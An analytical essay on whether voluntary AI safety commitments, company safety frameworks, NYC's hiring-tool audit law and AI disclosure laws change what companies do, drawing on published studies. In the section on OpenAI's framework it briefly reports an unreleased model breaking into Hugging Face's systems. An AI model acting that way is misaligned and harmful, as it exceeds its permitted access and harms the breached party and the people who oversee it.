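A developer that spends an extra month testing each model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. It might accept the delay if its rivals accepted it too, and since 2023 governments and companies have tried to arrange this through joint public promises. Breaking these voluntary commitments carries no legal penalty in itself, so companies need some other reason to keep them.

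### Two companies and one safeguard

Suppose two rival companies each choose whether to keep a costly safeguard or drop it. The table gives one company's payoff.

| | Rival keeps the safeguard | Rival drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the safeguard | 4 | 0 |
| Company drops it | 3 | 2 |

A company that is sure its rival will keep the safeguard should keep it too, because 4 is more than 3. If it is sure its rival will drop the safeguard, it should drop it too, because 2 is more than 0. Usually it isn't sure. If the rival keeps the safeguard with probability p, keeping it is worth 4p to the company and dropping it is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2. The company should therefore keep the safeguard only if p is at least 2/3.

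Game theorists call this an assurance game. A promise can work here without a penalty, because both companies already prefer that both keep the safeguard, and each only needs more confidence that the other will. If a joint announcement raises each company's estimate of p from 50% to 80%, both should keep the safeguard.

If the payoff for dropping the safeguard alone rises from 3 to 5, perhaps because the first company to release a model wins a large contract, dropping it is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 3p + 2. That is more than the 4p from keeping it, even when the rival is certain to keep its word. In this prisoner's dilemma, both companies drop the safeguard and get 2 each, although each would have got 4 if both had kept it.

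In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise helps only if there is a penalty for breaking it. Suppose angry staff and bad publicity would reduce the company's payoff by 1.5 if it dropped the safeguard. Dropping it is then worth 3p + 0.5, where p is the chance that the rival keeps its own safeguard, and keeping it is at least as good once p reaches 1/2. Repetition can also help, since companies release many models. If each company responds to a broken promise by dropping the safeguard for good, the first to break it gains 1 now and loses 2 in every later round. But this threat works only if companies can see whether their rivals have kept the safeguard, and much of what they promise happens in private.

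In larger groups, companies need more trust in each rival. Suppose that in the original game, everyone who keeps the safeguard gets 0 if even one company drops it. In a group of six, each company then needs at least a 2/3 chance that all five rivals will keep it. If the rivals decide independently, each has to be about 92% likely to do so. In a group of 16, the figure is about 97%.

### Sixteen companies' promises to the White House

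In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines how much evidence the 16 companies had published that they were keeping the promises.

The researchers turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original text. One indicator is whether the company has a programme to detect insider threats, and another is whether it takes steps to protect children. The researchers accepted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately and agreed on 75.6%. After a rough correction for chance, agreement was about 0.5 on a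 scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the promises.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with companies and governments | 53% |
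| Red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find faults) | 35% |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34% |
| Protecting model weights from theft | 17% or 23% |

The study gives two average scores for protecting model weights because it scores Palantir, a data-analysis company, inconsistently. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, which produces the 17% average in the abstract. The detailed table gives Palantir full marks, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies with zero. Either way, most companies had published nothing that earned a point.

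Other points were easy to get. Eight companies don't make models that produce audio or images, but they still received all four points for the commitment to mark such content. Excluding that commitment, the overall average would be 47%. Every company also earned a point for reporting what its model can do, which it would want to advertise anyway.

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69.0% on average, and the eight that signed in September scored 44.6%. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' existing practices fit the commitments better. Six of the seven early signers also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and they had the six highest scores in the study. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, below the later signers' average. Inflection is only one company, but signing early may have mattered less than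 being the kind of developer that joins the forum.

### What would the companies have done anyway?

The study scored companies only once, so it can't show whether they changed. The promises added about three points if the same companies would have scored 50% without them, and 33 points if they would have scored 20%. Scoring documents from before July 2023 would provide a baseline, and scoring developers that never signed, such as Mistral, would provide a rough comparison group.

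Some of the evidence may even predate the promises. The researchers supplemented their own search with an AI search tool, which they asked what each company had done "since the beginning of 2023", about six months before the first companies signed. A company could therefore have earned a point for a safety programme from that spring that had nothing to do with its promise.

A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments either. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. The July 2023 version also covered only models more powerful than any then available, so a company that never built one arguably had little to do. Scores can also overstate what a company did, because the researchers gave credit for helpful steps even when the company also undermined them. Meta earned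 the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

The promises are most likely to have mattered where a company had little commercial reason to act. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, test their models. No other company earned the point for sharing information with the government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the same month they promised to establish or join a body for sharing safety standards. The promise may have led to the forum, or the companies may have promised something they were already about to do.

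Wang and colleagues make three recommendations:

- Commitments should be precise about their goals and about what evidence would show that a company has met them.
- They should be targeted at particular companies or roles, because a promise to protect weights makes little sense for a company that hardly develops models.
- The public should be able to verify them, for instance through a report from each company six months after signing.

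The last recommendation comes closest to addressing the counterfactual problem, because the researchers want these reports to help clarify whether companies did anything they would not otherwise have done. But a company may not know this, and it has a reason to exaggerate. A report on what it was already doing when it signed would be easier to check.

### Seoul and the spread of safety frameworks

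In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Seven of them, including Mistral, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), had not signed the White House promises. The central promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, that 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026. Even if all 12 companies were among the 16 that signed in Seoul, four signatories would still have had no framework almost two years later.

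Imitation is a good explanation for the earliest frameworks. OpenAI published one in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024, when no law required it. Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped to start a "race to the top" and credits its policy with encouraging both companies to publish theirs. Williams and Freund also write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. But METR had proposed the idea first, so some of the resemblance could come from its proposal. Anthropic also has an interest in claiming that others followed its lead.

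Governments were also applying pressure from the start. Anthropic welcomed the British government's support for such policies in its 2023 *Responsible Capability Scaling*, before OpenAI had one. Google DeepMind published its framework only a few days before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon then published theirs in February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline. The three companies are unlikely to have finished in the same month by chance, so the Seoul promise very probably affected at least when they published. Without it, they might still have published something later, since European rules were on the way.

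Law best explains many of the later documents, such as OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and the frameworks that other developers updated as legal deadlines approached. Anthropic and GovAI's researchers both say that the voluntary frameworks, in turn, informed the laws in California, New York and the EU. This may be the most lasting effect of the voluntary commitments, although a law that makes developers follow their own frameworks is only as strict as those frameworks.

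There is much less evidence about whether companies follow their safety frameworks than about whether they publish them. The best evidence comes from Anthropic's account of its own work. Its policy called for stronger safeguards, known as ASL-3, once a model might help someone with modest resources to make chemical or biological weapons. The company says it developed better classifiers to comply. These are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It activated the safeguards in May 2025. This account is self-reported, but it is specific, and the safeguards cost money to build and run.

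Anthropic also reviewed its first year under the policy and listed several small failures, such as finishing one set of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The company probably would not have recorded such a short delay if its staff were ignoring the rule. Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed tests.

### How the pause pledges weakened

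The most demanding promise in Anthropic's first policy was to pause the training of more powerful models, or delay their release, if its safety procedures couldn't keep up. OpenAI and Anthropic later added or widened exceptions that depend on what their rivals do.

| Date | Company | What the company said it would do |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | Pause if safety procedures fall behind, with an exception for an "extreme emergency" |
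| October 2024 | Anthropic | Possibly lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Possibly adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Drop the general pledge and delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors |

OpenAI attached conditions to its exception. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective. Fortune (2025) reported that the exception still drew criticism. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* said the new version "isn't much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to the most dangerous level of capability.

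Anthropic's change was more visible because its earlier language was so plain. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophe unless the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, Anthropic removed this language and turned the strictest safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it will promote but can't promise to follow alone.

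Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives as its main reason that if one developer pauses while others continue, those with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful developer will lose its ability to do safety research. In terms of the game, Anthropic expects to be the company that keeps the safeguard alone and gets 0. An executive told TIME, as Semafor reported, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledges that the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

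The company also had trouble telling when a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic adds that some of the safeguards may be impossible for one company to implement alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

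In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says many outsiders think Anthropic simply broke its commitments, and some conclude no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Williams and Freund are less harsh. They worry that the company is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that others will use the change as an excuse. But they never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also point out that a burdensome pledge gives a company a reason not to admit its model has crossed a threshold.

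This defence is reasonable, but it doesn't justify every part of the change. As Williams and Freund observe, Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could relax if rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker ones and will adopt stricter ones if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead. When both companies in the game follow conditional rules like these, the result depends on where they start. If both start with the safeguard and relax it only when the other does, both can keep it and get 4 each. If both start without it and wait for the other to adopt it, they stay at 2 each.

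The remaining promises to delay also depend on evidence that will be hard to get. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that can automate or dramatically accelerate the work of top research teams. The company will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk and Anthropic's own safeguards are worse. Anthropic expects that it often won't know whether either condition is met. It says it remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so.

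### Promises about levels nobody had reached

Some of the earlier promises were also weak because companies had not decided what they were promising. When Anthropic announced its policy in 2023, it had not written the measures for ASL-4, but committed to writing them before it reached ASL-3. In March 2025 it dropped a related commitment to define the tests for each level before developing models at the level below, explaining that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups. It activated ASL-3 two months later. In February 2026 it described the higher levels as still largely undefined.

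OpenAI had a similar gap. In August 2026 it said that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity, and that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also paused some training that month, which is the closest example of a company keeping a promise to pause. The framework may have contributed, because it defined the level that prompted concern. But another unreleased OpenAI model had just broken into Hugging Face's systems, and a breach like that could easily have led a company without a framework to pause.

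None of this shows that existing safeguards got worse. Williams and Freund say that Anthropic kept them and weakened only its promises about the future. In return, it now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of safety goals, and commissions a yearly outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. These documents will make the company's conduct easier to study, but they may not show whether the policy changed it. For example, Anthropic announced on 2 April 2026 that it had met two of the goals, less than six weeks after introducing the new policy, so it had probably started that work before publishing the goals.

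### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of security incidents and public campaigns, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

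- internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to stop them hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards. They accept that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*.

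The accord does better than the 2023 promises on one of Wang and colleagues' recommendations, because it targets companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. It does less well on precision, because the auditors are to assess whether controls work "as intended" and each company decides what it intends. The accord has no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so one company could commission a six-month investigation and another a short document review. None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditors' findings. If rivals can't see one another's results, the accord does little to give each company the confidence that the game requires.

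It is also unclear how much of the accord is new. Five of the six companies had already made the White House promises, which included testing by outsiders, and all five earned the point for outside testing in Wang and colleagues' study. Auditing a company's controls goes further than testing a model. But Anthropic had already committed to a yearly outside review of its procedures and to regular reports to its board about possible breaches of its policy, so it could meet part of the accord without changing anything. Any effect is more likely to appear at a company that had no outside auditor or board committee before 29 September. Microsoft and Amazon, which signed the White House promises in 2023 but not the accord in 2026, could serve as a rough comparison.

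So far, the government has followed up by organising its own work on AI. On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). The Force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027, and may not cover whether the six companies have hired auditors.

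### Can a regulator enforce a voluntary promise?

A company can face legal consequences for breaking a promise that no law required it to make. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers. In 2014, Snapchat settled FTC charges that it had misled users by telling them their messages would disappear. No law had required Snapchat to delete the messages. By the same argument, an AI developer that advertises independent safety audits but never commissions any could be deceiving its customers.

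The argument works best for specific statements about the present. The FTC has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their decisions. The claim "An independent auditor has tested our controls" is true or false, and a bank choosing a model might well rely on it. It would be much harder to show that a company had broken a promise to "protect children" or to advance safety research.

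Pause pledges are a difficult case because a company can say it meant the pledge when it made it and later changed its mind. Anthropic publishes each new version of its policy with a list of changes, and OpenAI announced its exception in advance, so customers who read the current documents know the promises can change. A customer who signed a long contract because of the old pledge might have a stronger complaint.

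Enforcement could also change what companies are willing to promise. If the FTC pursued a developer for missing a precise commitment, lawyers at other developers would probably advise making vaguer ones, which would be harder to enforce and for researchers to score.

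## Do audit and disclosure laws change practice?

Unlike voluntary promises, laws can carry penalties. But many AI laws require companies only to test or publish something, not to make their products safe or fair, and leave customers, journalists, courts or the companies' own managers to act on the results. New York City's law on hiring tools is a good case for distinguishing compliance on paper from changed practice and reduced harm, because researchers have studied the published audits, the auditors and the enforcement.

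### How Local Law 144 works

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 on 5 July 2023. An employer there may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The tool's developer has no duties under the law, although it often holds the data the auditor needs.

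The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (2023) defines in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule*. Suppose 400 men and 300 women apply for a job, and a CV-ranking tool advances 160 of the men and 108 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 36%. The impact ratio for women is their rate divided by the rate of the group that the tool selects most often:

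0.36 / 0.40 = 0.9.

The auditor does the same for racial groups and for combinations of race and sex. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

American agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. This four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and Local Law 144 doesn't require a tool to meet it. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies with the city's law by publishing that number, though it may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

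Employers also decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Nobody outside the company can see how the employer weighs the criteria. An employer that gives the tool's ranking half the weight and two other criteria a quarter each is covered, but another could use the same tool, give the ranking and an interview equal weight, and owe applicants nothing under the law.

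### Eighteen audit reports from 391 employers

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for the required documents as a job seeker might. In October and November 2023, the students searched 391 employers' websites and their profiles on two recruitment platforms, for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed the employers to ask what the search had missed.

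The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit report and 12 a notice. The documents were probably even rarer than these figures suggest, because the researchers drew their sample from a list that included 14 employers already known from an earlier search to have audit reports. About three-quarters of the list went into the sample, so perhaps ten or eleven of the 18 reports came from those employers.

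The students found no audit report for 95% of employers, but the study can't show that these employers broke the law. Some might not use such a tool, might not know about the law, might have decided their tool isn't covered, or might still be looking for an auditor. Others might have commissioned an audit and kept it private, or posted it somewhere the students didn't look. A missing notice doesn't prove a violation either, since the law lets employers send notices directly to applicants, and the students didn't apply for any jobs.

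Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell whether a missing document is a violation, because only the employer knows whether the law applied to it. The study found reports from 14 of the 267 employers with New York jobs, which is consistent with very different compliance rates. The rate would be 100% if only those 14 used covered tools, but 7% if 200 employers did.

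Only 26 employers answered the researchers' emails, and 23 of them said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers couldn't check whether this was true, because the city had no central register of audits and no list of employers that use these tools.

### What happened inside the companies?

One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York to comply with the law, but still used them elsewhere. The law changed this employer's conduct, but the employer looks the same in a count of audit reports as one that ignored the law. Whether its applicants were better off depends on how its human recruiters compare with the tool, which the law doesn't require anyone to measure.

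Groves and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023 for *Auditing Work*. Some described real changes. One said the law had led clients to think about responsible use of AI and to gather information about a system in a single document. Another said such a document helped non-technical staff feel entitled to a say in how their company used AI. These accounts are plausible, but several interviewees sell consulting on this kind of work, and they were describing clients who had chosen to hire them.

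The interviewees were more critical of the audits themselves. Software vendors were reluctant to hand over data, and some employers had never collected information on sex or race. One client assumed that half its applicants were women because about half of Americans are. The rules gave so little guidance on sampling that, as one auditor pointed out, a dishonest auditor could easily pick the rows of data that made a tool look good. Some employers had used another department of their own company as the supposedly independent auditor.

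Several auditors also had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. These accounts deserve more weight than the praise, because auditors gain little by admitting that clients withhold their work. Clients also have a financial reason to withhold it. The maximum fine for a single continuing violation is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and an employer that hides its audit may never be caught. But publishing a ratio below 0.8 gives federal regulators and rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination case that could cost far more.

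The published audits may therefore make the tools in use look much better than they are. Suppose 100 employers commission audits, and 60 of the tools have impact ratios below 0.8. If 20 of the 40 employers with good results publish them but only 6 of the 60 with bad results do, the public sees 26 audits, of which 77% are good, compared with 40% of all 100. In the first months of the law, Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors told Groves and colleagues that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market failed the four-fifths rule.

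### Can the published audits show whether hiring is fairer?

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) gathered every report they could find up to early November 2024. This larger collection had 44 reports containing 116 audits, and 53% of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That at first seems to contradict the finding that almost all the ratios were above 0.8.

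Much of the difference comes from counting audits instead of ratios. The earlier collection had about 30 ratios per report. If each ratio independently had a 2.3% chance of being below 0.8 (the rate implied by nine out of 386), about half of all 30-ratio reports would include at least one. Low ratios probably cluster in the worst audits, though, so the newer collection may still contain worse results. Even so, the two figures alone don't show a sudden decline in fairness.

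A low ratio doesn't prove discrimination either. The auditor compares every group with the group that did best, and when there are many groups, some small ones will fall well behind by chance. All the ratios below 0.8 involved race, or race combined with sex. Gerchick and colleagues found that 41% of the sets of results containing such a ratio had a group of non-white applicants whose rate was less than four-fifths that of a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern.

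Missing information is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and the auditor left those people out of the calculation. Say 100 more people had applied for the job in the earlier example without giving their sex. The auditor would still report a ratio of 0.9 for women. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 108 out of 400, or 27%, and the true ratio would be 0.68. If the tool advanced all 100 instead, the ratio would be 1.3.

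Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave enough information. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8, but the researchers recognise that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the other applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

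Some audits contained little or no evidence about the employer's own hiring. The law lets employers share an audit based on pooled data from several users of the same tool, and readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. When there isn't enough real data, the law also lets auditors use invented test data, as 16% of the reports did. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, which will usually produce fair-looking results even if the real tool is biased.

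The required measure can also miss disparities in who gets interviewed. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 are men, women are a quarter as likely as men to get an interview.

The audits can't show whether tools became fairer after July 2023. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some successors seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier reports, and the reports generally didn't make clear whether the tool had changed between audits. The 12 missing successors are another case of null compliance, since those employers may have stopped using the tool, decided it wasn't covered, or neglected to comply.

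A better study would compare selection rates before and after July 2023, both in New York and among employers elsewhere that use the same tools. But a vendor that fixed its tool for New York customers would probably sell the fixed version everywhere, and the comparison would then not show the law's main benefit.

### Weak enforcement

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, relied on complaints. Applicants often cannot tell that a tool ranked them, or how much weight the employer gave the ranking, so an absence of complaints is little evidence of compliance.

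In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". When state auditors called the city's helpline about problems with hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the right department. The city had found one problem in the published material of 32 companies, while the state auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same material.

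The gap between one and 17 shows that the city's checks were superficial. The 17 problems were only potential ones, and a single company might have had several, so we can't conclude that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The problems also concerned paperwork. Crowell & Moring's *NYC Releases FAQs on Automated Employment Decision Law* explains that the city department doesn't decide whether a tool discriminates and refers such claims to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

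The law's results are hard to interpret because researchers have mostly studied it under weak enforcement, when companies could ignore it at little risk. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of tools where appropriate. A demonstration could reduce null compliance more than another check of company websites, because an inspector could ask how much weight recruiters give the tool's ranking. If the number of published audits then rises sharply, poor enforcement was probably a large part of the problem.

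### Three mistakes in disclosure laws

Similar problems affect laws on what developers must reveal about their training data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026 and requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data. It also covers the EU AI Act and the GDPR, the EU's general law on personal data. Several of the researchers also work on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, so they are not opponents of disclosure. They describe three fallacies, each assuming that one step in the law's theory of change will follow from the step before.

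The first is a specification gap, where the information a law requires can't achieve the law's aim. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their data includes copyrighted material, but a novelist can't tell from a "yes" whether a developer used her book. She would need to ask about that particular book, and none of the laws gives her the right to. The EU AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems to be "sufficiently representative", but an outside auditor would need a large random sample of the data, or all of it, to check. Even representative data doesn't guarantee a fair model, because other choices developers make during training also affect the result.

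Disclosure laws are poorly enforced when nobody makes sure that companies disclose what they should, or that the disclosures are true. California's AB 2013 doesn't name an enforcing agency. The state's attorney general can probably act under a general law on unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, whereas fines under the EU AI Act can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Checking whether disclosures are true is even harder, because testing a model often can't show what data the developer used. A model can learn from a document without reproducing it, and it can produce a passage that wasn't in its training data.

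Advocates of AI disclosure often cite nutrition labels as the example to follow. Shen and colleagues point out that American regulators tested random samples of food in 1994 and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The regulators later stopped this kind of sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

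The third fallacy, the impact gap, is to assume that accurate information will change what companies do. This happens only if readers understand the information and have a better product to switch to, and if companies respond by improving rather than by rewording the disclosure. After the United States began requiring sesame to be labelled as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because over-reporting an allergen is less risky for a company than omitting it. This left people with allergies fewer products to choose from.

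The first disclosures under AB 2013 have a similar weakness. Google posted a brief statement for all its generative AI services, acknowledging that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material. That wording protects Google from a charge of concealment, but it would be true of almost any large developer. OpenAI's document is also short and general. Anthropic gave the most detail, including some on how it acquires and processes data. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and violates their free speech. Shen and colleagues conclude that none of the published statements gives enough information to change how developers use data.

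The vagueness comes partly from the text of the law. After industry objected to the bill, legislators replaced "a description" of the datasets with "a high-level summary" and allowed developers to give a range instead of the number of data points. Similarly, in New York, people familiar with the drafting told Groves and colleagues that vendors and large employers had lobbied for the narrow definition of a covered tool.

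### The case for disclosure

Much of the criticism of Local Law 144 depends on information disclosed under the law. Without those disclosures, Gerchick and colleagues would have had far fewer figures to analyse, and journalists and civil rights groups would know less about the tools. Few applicants will read a table of impact ratios, but one researcher or lawyer who does can act for thousands of them. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend writing disclosure laws for intermediaries such as journalists, academics and charities, who can explain the information to everyone else.

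A law can also change practice before anyone publishes audit results. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that clients went through something like the stages of grief on seeing their results, beginning with the belief that they must have supplied the wrong data. An employer that accepts a bad result may repair the tool or drop it, and the public may never see that result. This benefit is plausible, but studies of published reports would miss it, just as they would miss an employer that filed away a bad result and kept using the tool unchanged.

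Several of the failures come from design choices that legislators could change. A central register would save researchers hundreds of hours of searching, and a standard format would let them compare one year with the next. Null compliance would shrink if every large employer had to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, with the reason. A false statement would then be a violation that a regulator could investigate, whereas the absence of a report on a website doesn't prove a violation. Employers would still have a reason to hide bad results unless the law also required them to fix or abandon a tool that failed.

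The EU's rules on training-data summaries already include some of these features. Providers of general-purpose models have had to use a common template since August 2025. The European Commission enforces the rules and has been able to impose fines since August 2026. Shen and colleagues think this should produce better compliance than AB 2013, but they leave open whether the summaries will be informative enough to change anything.

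### New documents or new conduct in California and the EU?

California's SB 53, a separate law from AB 2013, covers developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power. Its heaviest duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Those larger companies must publish a safety framework and review it every year. The law focuses on transparency and risk management, and creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, as Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes.

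Developers published or updated safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but these documents aren't by themselves evidence of new work. OpenAI based its framework on a policy it already had. According to the law firm ZwillGen, developers can also meet SB 53's transparency report requirement with a system card or model card. A company that already published such a card with every release might not have to run any extra tests.

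Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. This is the duty most likely to change what companies do, because a company that had never assessed those risks would have to start or claim that it had nothing to send. However, the public can't directly observe how companies respond. The main duties took effect on 1 January 2026, but the state's anonymised reports don't begin until 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). Even then, researchers won't be able to use the anonymised information to compare a particular developer's conduct before and after the law.

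Null compliance should be less of a problem here than in New York, at least for the biggest developers, because the law clearly covers companies such as OpenAI and Google. To tell whether it covers a smaller developer, an outsider may need to know how much computing power went into a model, which many companies keep secret. A lack of incident reports will still be ambiguous because, as with the non-profit's template, outsiders can't tell a company that has no incidents from one that doesn't report them.

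SB 53 prohibits large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or about whether they follow their own frameworks. This makes a specific claim, such as that the company tests every model before employees can use it, more credible than it would be in a voluntary policy. But companies may respond with vaguer wording, as with FTC enforcement of voluntary promises. Comparing the 2025 and 2026 frameworks sentence by sentence would show whether they did.

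The effects of the California and EU laws will be hard to separate. The California duties and the EU fines began within months of each other, and most large developers sell their models in both places, so there is no similar group of companies subject to neither. Researchers could instead compare different kinds of disclosure by the same companies. If scores in the Foundation Model Transparency Index rise much more on questions that match the EU's template than on questions about disclosures neither law requires, the EU's rules are probably the main reason, although California's AB 2013 requires some of the same disclosures. To learn whether developers also changed which data they use, researchers would need evidence from inside the companies, such as licensing contracts or records of datasets they stopped using.

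## Do platform rules, templates and guidance change the habits of developers and users?

Effects are easier to measure among the people who share models, code and web pages online than among a few large developers. There are thousands of these people, so the invented audit's problem of having too few cases to compare almost disappears. Platforms also log what they do, and researchers can introduce a rule in stages.

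Logs show that a developer filled in a form, but not whether the answers are true or whether the developer works any differently.

### Model cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face encourages developers to publish a model card with each model they upload, and provides guidelines on what it should cover. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that 32,111 (43%) of the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 had a card. These models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so popular models were much more likely to have one.

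The researchers then used keywords to find out which sections each card contained.

| Section | All cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Most developers who adopted the form therefore left out the parts a cautious user would need most. Over time, the training section became more common, while the limitations and evaluation sections became rarer.

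The environmental section was also becoming more common, but mostly because of software. Of the 639 cards that had one, 542 used text matching the template of a tool that builds models automatically and writes part of the card. Only about 97 developers out of 32,000 seem to have written the section on their own. The tool's default text still provides useful emissions figures, but it isn't evidence that developers have formed a new habit.

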